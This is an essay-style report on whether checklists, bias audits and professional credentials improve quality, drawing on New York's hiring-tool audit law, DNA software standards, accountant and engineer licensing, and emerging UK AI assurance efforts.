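New York City has tried to make employers prove that their hiring software is fair. It enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose among candidates must get a yearly "bias audit" from an independent auditor, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool.

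The audit consists mainly of one calculation. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, the auditor works out the share of applicants whom the tool selected. The auditor then computes

*impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group*

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Under their long-standing four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method works against a group, though the federal employment commission calls it a rule of thumb. New York's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

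Few employers published audits or notices to candidates at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. In September 2024, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that about 25 companies had audits and that there had been no enforcement actions. It also reported that some employers had become wary of using the tools.

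Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 116 audits from 31 organisations by November 2024. About 2% of the Fortune 500 had published one. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so employers did not publish only flattering numbers. But the researchers found several ways in which an audit could follow the rules and tell a reader little about bias:

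- **Missing data.** In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out.
- **Other employers' data.** An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from many users of a tool, even if none of it came from its own hiring.
- **Invented data.** An auditor may use test data when real data are too scarce. At least one gave imaginary applicants random scores. Random scores will produce ratios close to 1 however biased the tool is.
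- **The wrong cut-off.** For tools that score applicants, the law compares how many in each group scored above the median, but employers often interview only those near the top.

Missing data can change a result greatly. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also screened 50 people of unknown sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If they were all women and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits wherever auditors disclosed enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

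The cut-off matters just as much. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

The city did not check the audits closely either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. City staff had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same 32. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of the recommended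 changes, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

Enforcement may now become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. More inspections would probably increase the number of audits, but would reveal more about bias only if the city also changed what an audit must measure.

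### When an audit meets the standard and misses its purpose

A more technical standard can fail in a similar way. American crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as if someone else did instead.

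A laboratory has to test the software before using it on real cases. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets out how. The tests were meant to show each laboratory which kinds of sample the software handles badly, so that it would stop using the software on those. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested.

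In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared the standard with five published test reports on STRmix, a program that 91 American laboratories use. They read each "shall" requirement as permissively as possible and found that all five reports could pass. None of the reports ruled out any type of sample on the basis of failures observed in testing.

The standard's wording made this possible. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" what happens when an analyst misjudges how many people contributed to a sample, which is a common error. At New York City's laboratory, analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed some actual contributors. Two other laboratories avoided the problem by giving the software the true number, which no analyst would know in a real case.

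The standard also requires "sufficient" testing but does not define the word. To check whether the software gave consistent answers, Maryland's state police ran it repeatedly on one four-person sample, while New York used eight samples of different kinds. The Maryland report described false negative rates of up to 16% as expected, but the laboratory had not stated beforehand what rate would be too high.

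The study doesn't show that ASB 018 made anyone's testing worse. Three of the five reports were older than the standard, and only one claimed to follow it. An accreditor might also read the rules more strictly than the researchers did, and two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. But the researchers' argument is about what the standard's wording allows, which anyone can check against the text. At least one court has treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the results.

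The same words would cause the same trouble in an AI standard. A developer could satisfy a rule that it "shall consider" red teaming by holding a meeting. If the rule instead required the developer to write down before testing which failures would stop a release, and to report afterwards which ones occurred, it would be much harder to satisfy without doing the work.

### The case for checklists

The realistic alternative to a checklist is usually an ordinary professional on a busy day, rather than the excellent expert with plenty of time that critics often use as the comparison. Ordinary professionals disagree with one another more than their managers realise. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to set prices for the same customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference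 was 55%. If AI governance staff vary as much, a company's risk rating may depend mainly on who wrote it.

New York's Comptroller found that city staff who reviewed the 32 bias audits had a checklist for the purpose, the "Enforcement Workbook", but did not use it. The Comptroller thought this helped explain why they missed so much.

A written list also gives outsiders something specific to examine and criticize. Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits because New York had prescribed the same ratio for all of them. Jin and colleagues could point to the wording in ASB 018 that allowed weak testing to pass. Outsiders could not have done either with an expert's private impression that a tool seemed fair. Lists are also easier to teach than judgment, which matters in a field with many newcomers.

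Structured methods can beat experts at spotting problems if someone has worked out how much each warning sign should count. *A Decision Aid for Assessing the Likelihood of Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Bell and Carcello, 2000) used 77 audits of fraudulent companies and 305 of honest ones to calculate a weight for each of several risk factors. The resulting formula was better than practising auditors at recognising the fraudulent companies and about as good with the honest ones.

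This result fits the experiments by Pincus and by Asare and Wright. A plain questionnaire leaves the auditor to decide how much the locked warehouse matters, while the formula's weight for it was derived from hundreds of known outcomes. AI risk specialists have few such records. Until they collect more, a scored questionnaire about AI risk will use guessed weights, and its total will look more precise than it is.

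### Which AI tasks suit a checklist

AI risk work includes all three uses, often within a single document.

| Task | What a list is good for | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing or updating a system | Reminding staff to turn on logging, name an owner and test the off switch | Keep it short, and have the team go through it together |
| The first hour of an incident | Reminding staff whom to call and what to save | Practise with it beforehand |
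| Testing for known attacks | Reminding testers to repeat attacks that worked before | Repeat the tests when the model changes |
| Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour | Catching omissions at the end of an open search | Give testers time to explore before they see the list |
| Impact assessment | Prompting staff about groups or harms they overlooked | Ask an open question first |
| Measuring bias in a hiring tool | Proving that the employer measured something comparable | Use the employer's own data and its real cut-off |
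| Arguing that a frontier model is safe | Showing which parts of the argument are missing | Pay someone to look for mistakes in it |

Of the AI risk practices, release checks are the most like a surgical checklist. The steps are known, each takes little time, and an engineer with a deadline may well forget one. A manager who wants the checks done properly has reason to be careful about publishing completion rates, given what Ontario's hospitals reported. Watching a few releases, or testing the off switch without warning, would reveal more than those rates.

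Impact assessments are harder because they mix all three uses. Staff are supposed to discover whom a system might hurt, remember the usual groups, and leave a record for regulators. One reasonable approach is to have people write down possible harms before they see any form. Suppose a hospital wants software that decides which patients to phone after an operation. A nurse, an engineer and a former patient would each list ways it could go wrong. The nurse might mention patients who share a phone with a relative, which few standard forms would include. The team would then turn to the form, which may remind them about disability or language. Nobody seems to have tested this order on AI systems, but the fault-tree experiments give a good reason to try it, because people who see the list first are likely not to look beyond it.

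Keeping the search for problems separate from the record that proves it was done may also make testers more candid. Testers who know that every note will go into a regulator's file have a reason to write down only problems they have already fixed. A company could let them keep rough notes and later publish a shorter account of what they tested, what failed and what the company changed. An outside reviewer would still need access to the notes, because otherwise the company could leave anything it wanted out of the published account.

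A checklist used as proof is most useful when the recipient can repeat part of the work. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcing agency in a standard format. If employers also had to submit the underlying data, with applicants' names removed, city staff could recalculate a sample of the ratios at the cut-offs employers actually use and easily spot an audit based on random numbers.

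## Whether credentials improve the quality of work

Even an imperfect exam could raise standards if studying for it makes people better at their jobs. Comparing people who hold a credential with people who don't is a misleading way to test this, because able and ambitious people are more likely to seek credentials. If a company's AIGP holders catch twice as many problems with AI systems as their colleagues do, the course may have taught them how, or the company's most careful people may have signed up for it.

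A certificate that merely picks out careful people is still useful for hiring, so an employer choosing between two applicants may not mind whether earning it also improved their work. The difference matters much more to a regulator considering making the certificate compulsory, because careless people who have to sit an exam will do better work only if they learn something from it.

### Fairer comparisons

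Researchers can estimate the effect of a licensing rule by comparing states that changed it in different years. If the number of new accountants falls by 20% in a state that has just tightened the rule, and by 5% in states that haven't, the rule probably accounts for the other 15 percentage points. This assumes that the number would otherwise have changed by a similar percentage in all of these states.

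Researchers can also compare people who barely passed a certification exam with people who barely failed. The AIGP's pass mark is 300, and someone who scores 301 probably knows no more than someone who scores 299. If the people who barely passed go on to do better work, the likely cause is the certificate itself, which may have got them a better job or more authority. But both groups studied for the exam, so this comparison can't show whether studying helped.

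Researchers can also compare inspections of the same factory by different inspectors at different times to see whether some kinds of inspector regularly find more problems than others.

### What economists expect from licensing

Most of the evidence concerns licences, which cover nearly 30% of American workers. Some economists think licences exist to protect customers who cannot judge quality for themselves. For example, an investor can't tell a careful audit from a careless one by reading the signed opinion, so the state sets a minimum standard for auditors. Others share the view Milton Friedman argued in 1962, that professions use licensing to keep out competitors and charge more, with little or no gain in quality.

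Under both views, a stricter licence will reduce the number of people who enter the profession, so a fall in entry doesn't show which view is right. The two views differ on whether quality improves. Quality could even fall, because an extra year of study costs the most for people who could earn a good salary during that year, and they may choose not to enter.

Voluntary certificates should have weaker effects of both kinds than mandatory credentials, since people without a certificate can still do the work. The difference shrinks if employers start to require the certificate.

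### The 150-hour rule for accountants

American accountants once needed 120 credit hours of college study, usually four years, to become CPAs. Florida raised this to 150 hours in 1983. In 1988, 84% of voting members of the accountants' institute, the AICPA, backed the same requirement, and every American jurisdiction eventually adopted it. Supporters said it would attract better candidates, improve audits, keep people in the profession and teach them to communicate.

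In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, Barrios (2021) used the different adoption dates to test these claims. He began by counting first-time CPA exam candidates from each university between 1984 and 2004. The rule cut that number by about 15%, after a rush of candidates in the year before it took effect.

The rule put off strong candidates as well as weak ones. The number who passed all four sections in one sitting fell by 10%, and the number who failed all four fell by 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of candidates who passed all four was 17% under the rule, compared with 16% without it. Anyone who looked only at pass rates might have concluded that the rule was working, even though fewer strong candidates were taking the exam.

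Barrios then used online résumés to follow the careers of 17,592 CPAs in 11 states. When he compared people of the same sex who had started work in the same year, he found no clear difference in how quickly CPAs who had trained under the rule and those who hadn't were promoted. At most, the rule could have brought a first promotion forward by about 95 days. Without that adjustment, CPAs who had trained under the rule were promoted faster, but they had graduated 14 years later on average, and promotions had become quicker for everyone. Barrios also found no clear difference in how long CPAs took to become partners, how long they stayed at a firm, or how soon they left public accounting.

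To test communication skills, Barrios compared how people described their jobs on their résumés. Those who had trained under the rule wrote slightly shorter descriptions of equal complexity. This is a crude measure of writing. Promotion is also an indirect measure of auditing skill, though Barrios found that both promotion and length of stay were associated with better audits at the state level. The résumés could also show differences where they existed, since people with master's degrees rose faster than those without.

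The study gives good reason to doubt that the extra year was worth its cost, but it did not test the CPA licence or the exam, because everyone in the sample had both. The rule was also vague about what to study, so a candidate could meet it without taking any more accounting than before. A short course on a specific skill might do better than 30 hours in almost any subject.

Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, found that entry fell 13% more among minority candidates than among others, and linked the gap to family income and financial aid.

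States have begun to relax the rule. In 2025 the AICPA and the association of state accountancy boards added a route to their model law that requires a bachelor's degree, two years' experience and the exam (Journal of Accountancy, *AICPA, NASBA approve new CPA licensure path*). By June 2026 about 42 states and Puerto Rico had passed similar laws (CFO Dive, *Tracking CPA licensure paths*, 2025, since updated). Missouri's new route opened on 28 August (Hagy, *Missouri signs CPA pathway bills into law*, 2026). Washington, D.C.'s mayor signed a bill that month, subject to review by Congress (Hagy, *D.C. mayor signs pathways bill*, 2026).

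Most of these laws keep the 150-hour route and add the new one. Legislators acted mainly because employers were short of accountants, and evidence about quality seems to have mattered less. Florida, the first state to adopt the rule, was still one of the few without an alternative in June. Employers may keep asking for the extra hours. A graduating student in Chicago told CFO Dive that recruiters usually answered "no we want the 150" when students raised the new route.

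### Dentists and midwives

Dentistry allows a more direct test because researchers can examine patients' teeth. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared the dental health of US Air Force recruits from across the country with how hard it was to become a licensed dentist in each state. Recruits from states with stricter licensing did not have better teeth, but dentists there charged more, according to NBER's *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health*.

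This comparison is weaker than one that follows a rule change, because states also differ in income, diet and fluoride in the water. If strict states had better dentists but higher prices led people to visit them less often, the two effects could have cancelled out. Young recruits are also a poor group for judging difficult treatment, which older patients need more often.

The Mercatus Center reviewed 19 studies of licensing and quality, as summarised by the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020). Three found that licensing helped consumers, four found that it hurt them, and the other twelve had unclear, mixed or neutral results. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and some of the twelve may have been too small to detect a benefit.

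Midwives provide one of the best cases for licensing. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that the midwife licensing laws American states and cities introduced between 1900 and 1940 reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%.

The difference is probably due in part to how much training practitioners already had. Dentists in lenient states already needed a licence, and accountants already needed a degree and an exam, while many midwives had no formal training at all. Doctors also knew by then that cleanliness prevented deadly infections after childbirth, so examiners had something useful to require. Like early midwifery, AI governance has many untrained newcomers, but its examiners have fewer proven practices to require.

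### Auditors in supplier factories

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, underpay workers or block fire exits. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory by different teams, and allowed for factors such as the year, team size and number of previous visits. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

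| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| One more training course for the team's best-trained member | 0.14 more |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more (about 6%) |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
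| A team member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| More of the team had training in a certification scheme | No clear difference |

The courses taught practical skills, such as how to spot a falsified payroll. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Experience helped too, though each extra year added less than the one before.

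The training in certification schemes covered the rules of a particular standard, such as SA8000, which deals with working conditions. Short and colleagues included this training only as a background factor, so their study is weak evidence that it is less effective than practical training. The training may also change which violations auditors look for without changing the total number they find.

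These are differences in what auditors recorded, and nobody went back to check whether the extra violations were real. A well-trained auditor might record trivial faults that others sensibly ignore. However, the company is unlikely to have sent its best-trained auditors to the worst factories, because it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability and made sure that each team had a qualified leader. The comparison within each factory makes that even less likely.

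In these figures, having the buyer pay for the audit was associated with about as many extra reported violations as giving the auditor four more training courses. This is consistent with the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors who already had credentials reported much more honestly once someone other than the audited company chose, paid and checked them.

### The argument over security certificates

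*A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity*, a 2010 report by a commission run by the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the certificates security staff held created "a dangerously false sense of security". One reason was that people and employers were spending scarce money on credentials that did not demonstrably make anyone better at dealing with security risks. The other was that the credentials focused on documenting compliance with policies and laws, when what mattered was finding and stopping attacks. The commission compared the field to nineteenth-century medicine, when many practitioners were self-taught and only some knew what they were doing.

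Kubota reported that ISC2, the association behind the CISSP, replied by surveying 700 security professionals about the commission's proposals. ISC2 said that people on the front line did not see certification as the problem. This was weak evidence, because many of those surveyed had probably earned certificates themselves, and the survey recorded their opinions rather than their results. The association's director, Hord Tipton, gave a better answer when he said that people wrongly took a certificate to mean that its holder was an expert in everything, but "we don't sell it that way" (Hoover (2010), in *Next In Cybersecurity Certifications*). If he was right, employers who read too much into the certificate were partly to blame.

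The Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency wanted certificates to be harder to earn, with a supervised practical test. The security researcher Michal Zalewski found this bizarre. In *Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency and your right to cyber* (2010), he objected that the commission was using the failings of existing certificates to argue for a new federal scheme. Dan Geer, a commission member, answered that he disliked certification too but thought it was coming anyway. He wrote that demand for security specialists exceeded supply, so the share of charlatans was rising. A certificate that excluded charlatans would be worth having even if it taught competent people nothing, though a determined charlatan can memorise answers.

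Nobody in this exchange compared how often certified and uncertified staff let attackers in. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because large companies attract more attacks and also employ more certified people. A good security manager may also discover break-ins that a poor one never notices, so the better manager's company may report more incidents.

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic kinds of technical protection, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The British government cites insurance figures showing that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer claims. Installing updates plausibly prevents many ordinary attacks, but organisations that seek the certificate probably took security more seriously to begin with, so the certificate itself may explain only part of the difference. A certificate that covers management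 procedures, as ISO/IEC 27001 mostly does, rather than specific technical protections might not have the same effect.

### A test for AI credentials

Probably no one has yet tested whether AI risk credentials improve outcomes. The credentials are new, serious AI failures are still rare at most companies, and it would be hard to trace a failure to a particular employee's training. Researchers could test the credentials without waiting for failures by giving AI systems with known faults to assessors with and without credentials and comparing how many faults each group finds.

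The researcher would start with people who want to take an AI risk course but have not yet taken it. The researcher would randomly assign half of them to take the course and exam immediately and the other half to wait until the study ended. Both groups would contain people keen enough to apply, so ambition would be unlikely to explain a difference in their work. The researcher should count everyone in the first group, including those who failed the exam. Dropping them would leave unusually able people in that group, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

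Each person would then spend two days assessing the same five AI systems, with the documents, logs and access that a real assessor would get. Four systems would contain five planted faults each, and one would have none. One system could be the insurer's agent that splits large claims. In another, the staff member meant to review the system's decisions could be approving every one within seconds.

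People who neither write the exam nor teach for it should choose the faults, preferably from real incidents. About half should be of kinds the exam covers and half of kinds it doesn't. An AI course could make people better at finding familiar faults and worse at finding others, which an average over all 20 faults would hide. Lists of red flags seemed to hinder auditors looking for fraud in much the same way.

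Graders who did not know which group an assessor belonged to would measure three things.

- **Detection.** This is the share of the 20 planted faults that the assessor found.
- **False alarms.** These are reported faults that do not exist. The system without planted faults is especially useful here, because an assessor who reports something wrong with everything will score well on detection.
- **Agreement.** This is how far two assessors from the same group find the same faults.

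Agreement between assessors is less clearly a virtue than the other two. Suppose two assessors each find 12 of 20 faults. If they find the same 12, a company that hires both learns of no further faults from the second. If their findings overlap only by chance, they share about 7 faults and find about 17 in total. A course that taught everyone the same method could therefore make individual reports more consistent but leave the whole profession missing the same faults.

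The number of assessors depends mainly on how much people vary. For a 5% risk of mistaking luck for a real difference, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the number needed in each group is about

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²*

where *s* is the standard deviation of people's detection scores and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose untrained assessors find half the faults on average, their scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the researcher wants to detect an improvement of 10 points. Then *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.01, or about 63. With two groups and some allowance for people who drop out, 150 volunteers would be enough.

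| Smallest improvement worth detecting | Assessors per group |
|---|---|
| 15 percentage points | 28 |
| 10 percentage points | 63 |
| 5 percentage points | 251 |

Planting more faults would not help much. With 40 instead of 20, the researcher would still need about 54 people per group to detect a 10-point improvement, because most of the variation comes from real differences in skill. A wider range of systems would be a better use of the money, since a result from five systems might not hold for a sixth.

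Paying 150 assessors $1,000 a day for two days would cost $300,000. Building realistic systems and grading the reports would add to the cost, but a large issuer could probably afford it. ISC2 sought 20 times as many volunteers for the trial of its AI security exam.

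## When to certify a young field, and how to keep its standards revisable

Professional bodies and governments are making decisions about AI credentials before anyone has run a trial to see whether the credentials work. Software engineers faced a similar decision in the late 1990s, when the Texas licensing board asked their two main societies to help define what an exam should test. Some engineers thought a licence would help their young field mature, while others wanted to wait until engineers knew how to make software reliably safe.

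### Texas and the computing societies

In 1968 the organisers of a NATO conference chose the term "software engineering" to be provocative, as Seidman recounts in *The Emergence of Software Engineering Professionalism*. They meant that programmers ought to work from theory and tested practice, as other engineers did. Thirty years later, in June 1998, Texas became the first US state to license software engineers.

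No software engineering exam existed, so the Texas board relied on experience. According to *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999), applicants needed a suitable degree, 16 years of engineering work (12 if the degree came from an accredited engineering programme) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers. Speed, who had run the board, called licensing "one of the logical developments of any maturing profession".

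The two societies were the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society. When an ACM panel asked the Texas board's representatives why they wanted to license software engineers, they replied, "To assure the public safety." The panel concluded that no licence available at the time could do that. According to *Not Now, Not Like This* in Communications of the ACM, programs had nothing like a building code, and nobody knew how to write a test that only safe programmers would pass.

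The ACM's council voted against licensing in May 1999, calling it premature. In June 2000 it also withdrew from the committee it shared with the IEEE Computer Society, which it thought had become too closely tied to licensing. The council's representatives explained in Communications of the ACM that the public would take a licence as an authoritative promise that its holder could produce dependable software, and that knowledge was "too immature to give such assurances".

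Some members of the panel had hoped that introducing licensing would make the field mature. A contributor to Communications of the ACM also argued that licensing "has a good track record of helping disciplines do so". Others thought states would license software engineers whatever the ACM did, so the ACM might as well help them do it properly. Bagert (1999), in *Licensing software engineers*, also considered licensing inevitable and wanted the IEEE Computer Society to keep leading the work.

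The IEEE Computer Society was less committed, and Seidman describes its attitude to licensing as "watchful waiting". It started a voluntary certification in 2002, continued work on the body of knowledge, and released a guide to it in 2004. About six years after the certification began, just over 600 people held it.

Nancy Leveson and John Knight led another ACM group, which studied software that can endanger lives. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM, they reported that the group unanimously opposed using the existing engineering licence. Examiners typically took three years to update a licensing exam, and most states' licences lasted for life. The examiners had also switched entirely to multiple choice after candidates challenged subjective marking, and the group thought multiple choice could not measure skill in building safe systems. The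 law exempted people who worked on their own employer's products, so it would not have covered most people who wrote dangerous software.

The group also expected licensing to change who decided what good engineering was. Courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. A licensed engineer could be sued for falling below professional standards, and jurors, judges and insurers would have to work out what those standards were. Insurers might then charge less to engineers who followed the practices that courts had approved. Kaner, a lawyer and software tester who had served in the group, went further than its joint report. In *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"*, he thought licensing was likely to do the profession serious harm.

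### An exam that hardly anyone took

Texas stopped granting engineering licences on experience alone in 2006. For the next seven years, software engineers who wanted a licence had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering. NCEES, the council that runs the national licensing exams, then agreed to develop a software exam. Ten state boards had written in support, and in an IEEE Computer Society survey two-thirds of the software engineers working in industry wanted a licensing exam.

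Few people took the software engineering PE exam. It began in 2013, and 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings, according to NCEES. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that it had 15 first-time takers in April 2017, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering exam. NCEES last offered it in April 2019.

This doesn't show that the ACM was right about the state of knowledge. Most software engineers had no legal need for a licence, and an NCEES director said that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards weren't regulating the work. Another obstacle, according to IEEE-USA, was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam. It covered subjects such as thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, and many competent software engineers had not studied for it.

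Britain had no such general exam. By 1999, software engineers there had been able to become chartered engineers for about a decade, but few had applied there either. Trevor Burridge, a consultant who wrote a sidebar to Speed's article, thought that employers didn't ask for chartered status because few people had it, and that few people applied because employers didn't ask for it. In Canada, three provinces were licensing software engineers by 2008, so licensing was at least workable in a young field. It is unclear whether licensing made Canadian software safer.

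The American exam was a commercial failure, but it probably did little harm, because an exam that only 81 people take cannot entrench an industry's habits. AI credentials could be more influential, because they are easier to obtain and employers already have some interest in them. Even so, an immature exam becomes much more dangerous when a large buyer or a legislature requires it, as the Pentagon did with security certificates. The decision to require an exam therefore deserves more scrutiny than its launch.

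### The 2013 criteria for cybersecurity

In 2013 a committee of the US National Research Council considered whether to professionalise cybersecurity. In the National Academies' *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*, it recommended deciding separately for each occupation within the field. It advised professionalising an occupation only if the occupation had well-defined and stable characteristics, its workers had shortcomings that professionalisation could remedy, and the benefits outweighed the costs.

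The committee described three main drawbacks. New requirements might keep people out of a field that needed them. Employers might become falsely certain about whom to hire, and reject self-taught hackers who were among the best in the field. Standards might be obsolete by the time everyone agreed on them, or might discourage people from learning more once they were certified. To limit the third problem, the committee suggested testing fundamental concepts, dividing the field into narrow specialties, updating content faster and recertifying people periodically.

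The committee found a compelling and widely accepted case for certification in only one specialty, digital forensics for court proceedings. Law and established procedure define that work fairly narrowly, and examiners can be retested as accepted techniques change. Even so, some agencies that employed forensic examiners did not want outside certification. The committee thought it was too early to license cybersecurity workers in general, because their engineering methods were less reliable than those of licensed engineers.

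A recent review helps in applying these criteria to AI assurance. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings, rather than the model alone. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58, of which fewer than 5% (at most two) referred to an established standard or certification. The 58 documents described more than 28 approaches and covered 33 qualities to be assessed, from robustness to trust. Over half did not identify the auditor.

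The review covers one kind of audit, mostly in academic work. The researchers ran their searches in November 2024 and left out ISO and IEEE standards themselves. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method without applying an existing one. The review is still good evidence that researchers who study whole AI systems have not settled on a method that an exam could test, although commercial auditors who certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 do use a standard.

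techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports similar gaps in Britain: no agreed competency framework for AI assurance, no clear career pathways and no professional body to uphold standards. techUK is a trade association for technology companies, some of which sell assurance.

| The committee's criterion | AI assurance in 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable knowledge and skills | Many competing methods, few of them tied to a standard | Mostly not |
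| Stable roles and boundaries | Auditors, lawyers, security staff and evaluators overlap | No |
| Well-defined career ladders | No clear route into the work in Britain | No |
| Agreed ethical standards | A British code is in preparation | Not yet |
| Evidence of shortcomings in the workforce | Assurance firms struggle to find people with the full range of skills | Yes |
| A compelling case that professionalisation would remedy them | Probably no trial of any AI risk credential | Not yet |

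The committee did not expect an occupation to meet every condition on stability, so this table does not rule out certification, but it does suggest starting with a narrow specialty. Auditing a company's procedures against ISO/IEC 42001 is probably the closest match to digital forensics, since the auditor works from a published standard and other people can check the result. Judging whether a frontier model might deceive its developers is about as different from digital forensics as possible.

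The criteria cover whether specialists agree on a stable body of knowledge, but not whether anyone has shown that the knowledge works. Forced password changes would have met them for decades, because nearly every security manager knew the rule and thought it sensible. Before certifying an AI specialty, a committee should also ask which of the specialty's main practices have been tested and what the tests found.

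### Why Britain chose people first

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to improve AI assurance. It could support certification or registration of the people who do the work, a quality mark for processes such as bias audits, or accreditation of assurance firms.

A mark for processes would make services more consistent and might help British firms sell abroad. But the government worried about cost as well as the risk of implying a false consensus. Its evidence came from Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where certification took an average of six months to a year and many companies stayed out because of the price. AI assurance firms also combine several processes differently for each client, so clients might learn little about the whole job from a certificate for one process.

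Accrediting firms posed a different problem because few standards existed to accredit them against. The remaining option was to certify people. The government thought professionalisation had the most potential in the near term, but that setting up a regulator and a professional standard immediately "may be premature".

In June 2026 it launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the consortium, and Emma McGuigan chairs it. The other founding member organisations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. Two independent experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith, are also members. techUK runs a separate advisory group for industry.

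| Workstream | What it should produce in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of what AI assurance professionals need to know and do |
| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people |
| Information access | Requirements on the information that assurance providers need |
| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on data standards and on fitting British rules to foreign ones |
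| Building the profession | A vision paper and recommendations on later professionalisation |

The code of ethics is a sensible place to begin. It could require assessors to disclose who paid them, state what they did not test, and turn down work they aren't competent to do. None of these duties depends on which testing method is best, so they should last longer than a list of techniques. The National Academies committee likewise saw few drawbacks in codes of ethics. The skills framework is riskier because its writers have to define what a competent person can do, and they may fall back on the most familiar methods.

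Registration also seems to be coming sooner than the government first planned. In the roadmap, the consortium would finish the code and the skills framework before working towards certification or registration, but BCS now lists a registration process among the first year's outputs. BCS had called for registration before it took on the consortium. It has long experience of running professional registers, but it would also gain members and influence from a new one. BSI and UKAS have similar interests, since BSI sells AI audits and UKAS accredits certifiers. None of the organisations among the core members develops frontier models or specialises in testing them as METR does.

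By September 2026 the consortium was working on the code, the skills framework and a map of what information developers should give assessors, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The first year runs until mid-2027, so it is too early to call this slow. A related government fund, £11 million for new assurance methods, may be running late. The roadmap had applications opening in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still planning a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

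### Stating the result instead of the method

Standards bodies can wait to certify a field so that they don't lock in a bad practice, but they can also write requirements that are easier to change or that need changing less often. For example, they can specify the result that people must achieve and let them choose the method.

ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees, made a change of this kind in the late 1990s. It had prescribed much of the curriculum, but its new Engineering Criteria 2000 (EC2000) instead listed eleven things that graduates should be able to do, such as design a system, work in a team and understand their ethical responsibilities. Each school had to measure whether its students could do them and use the findings to improve its courses. ABET kept a few rules about content, including a required year of mathematics and basic science.

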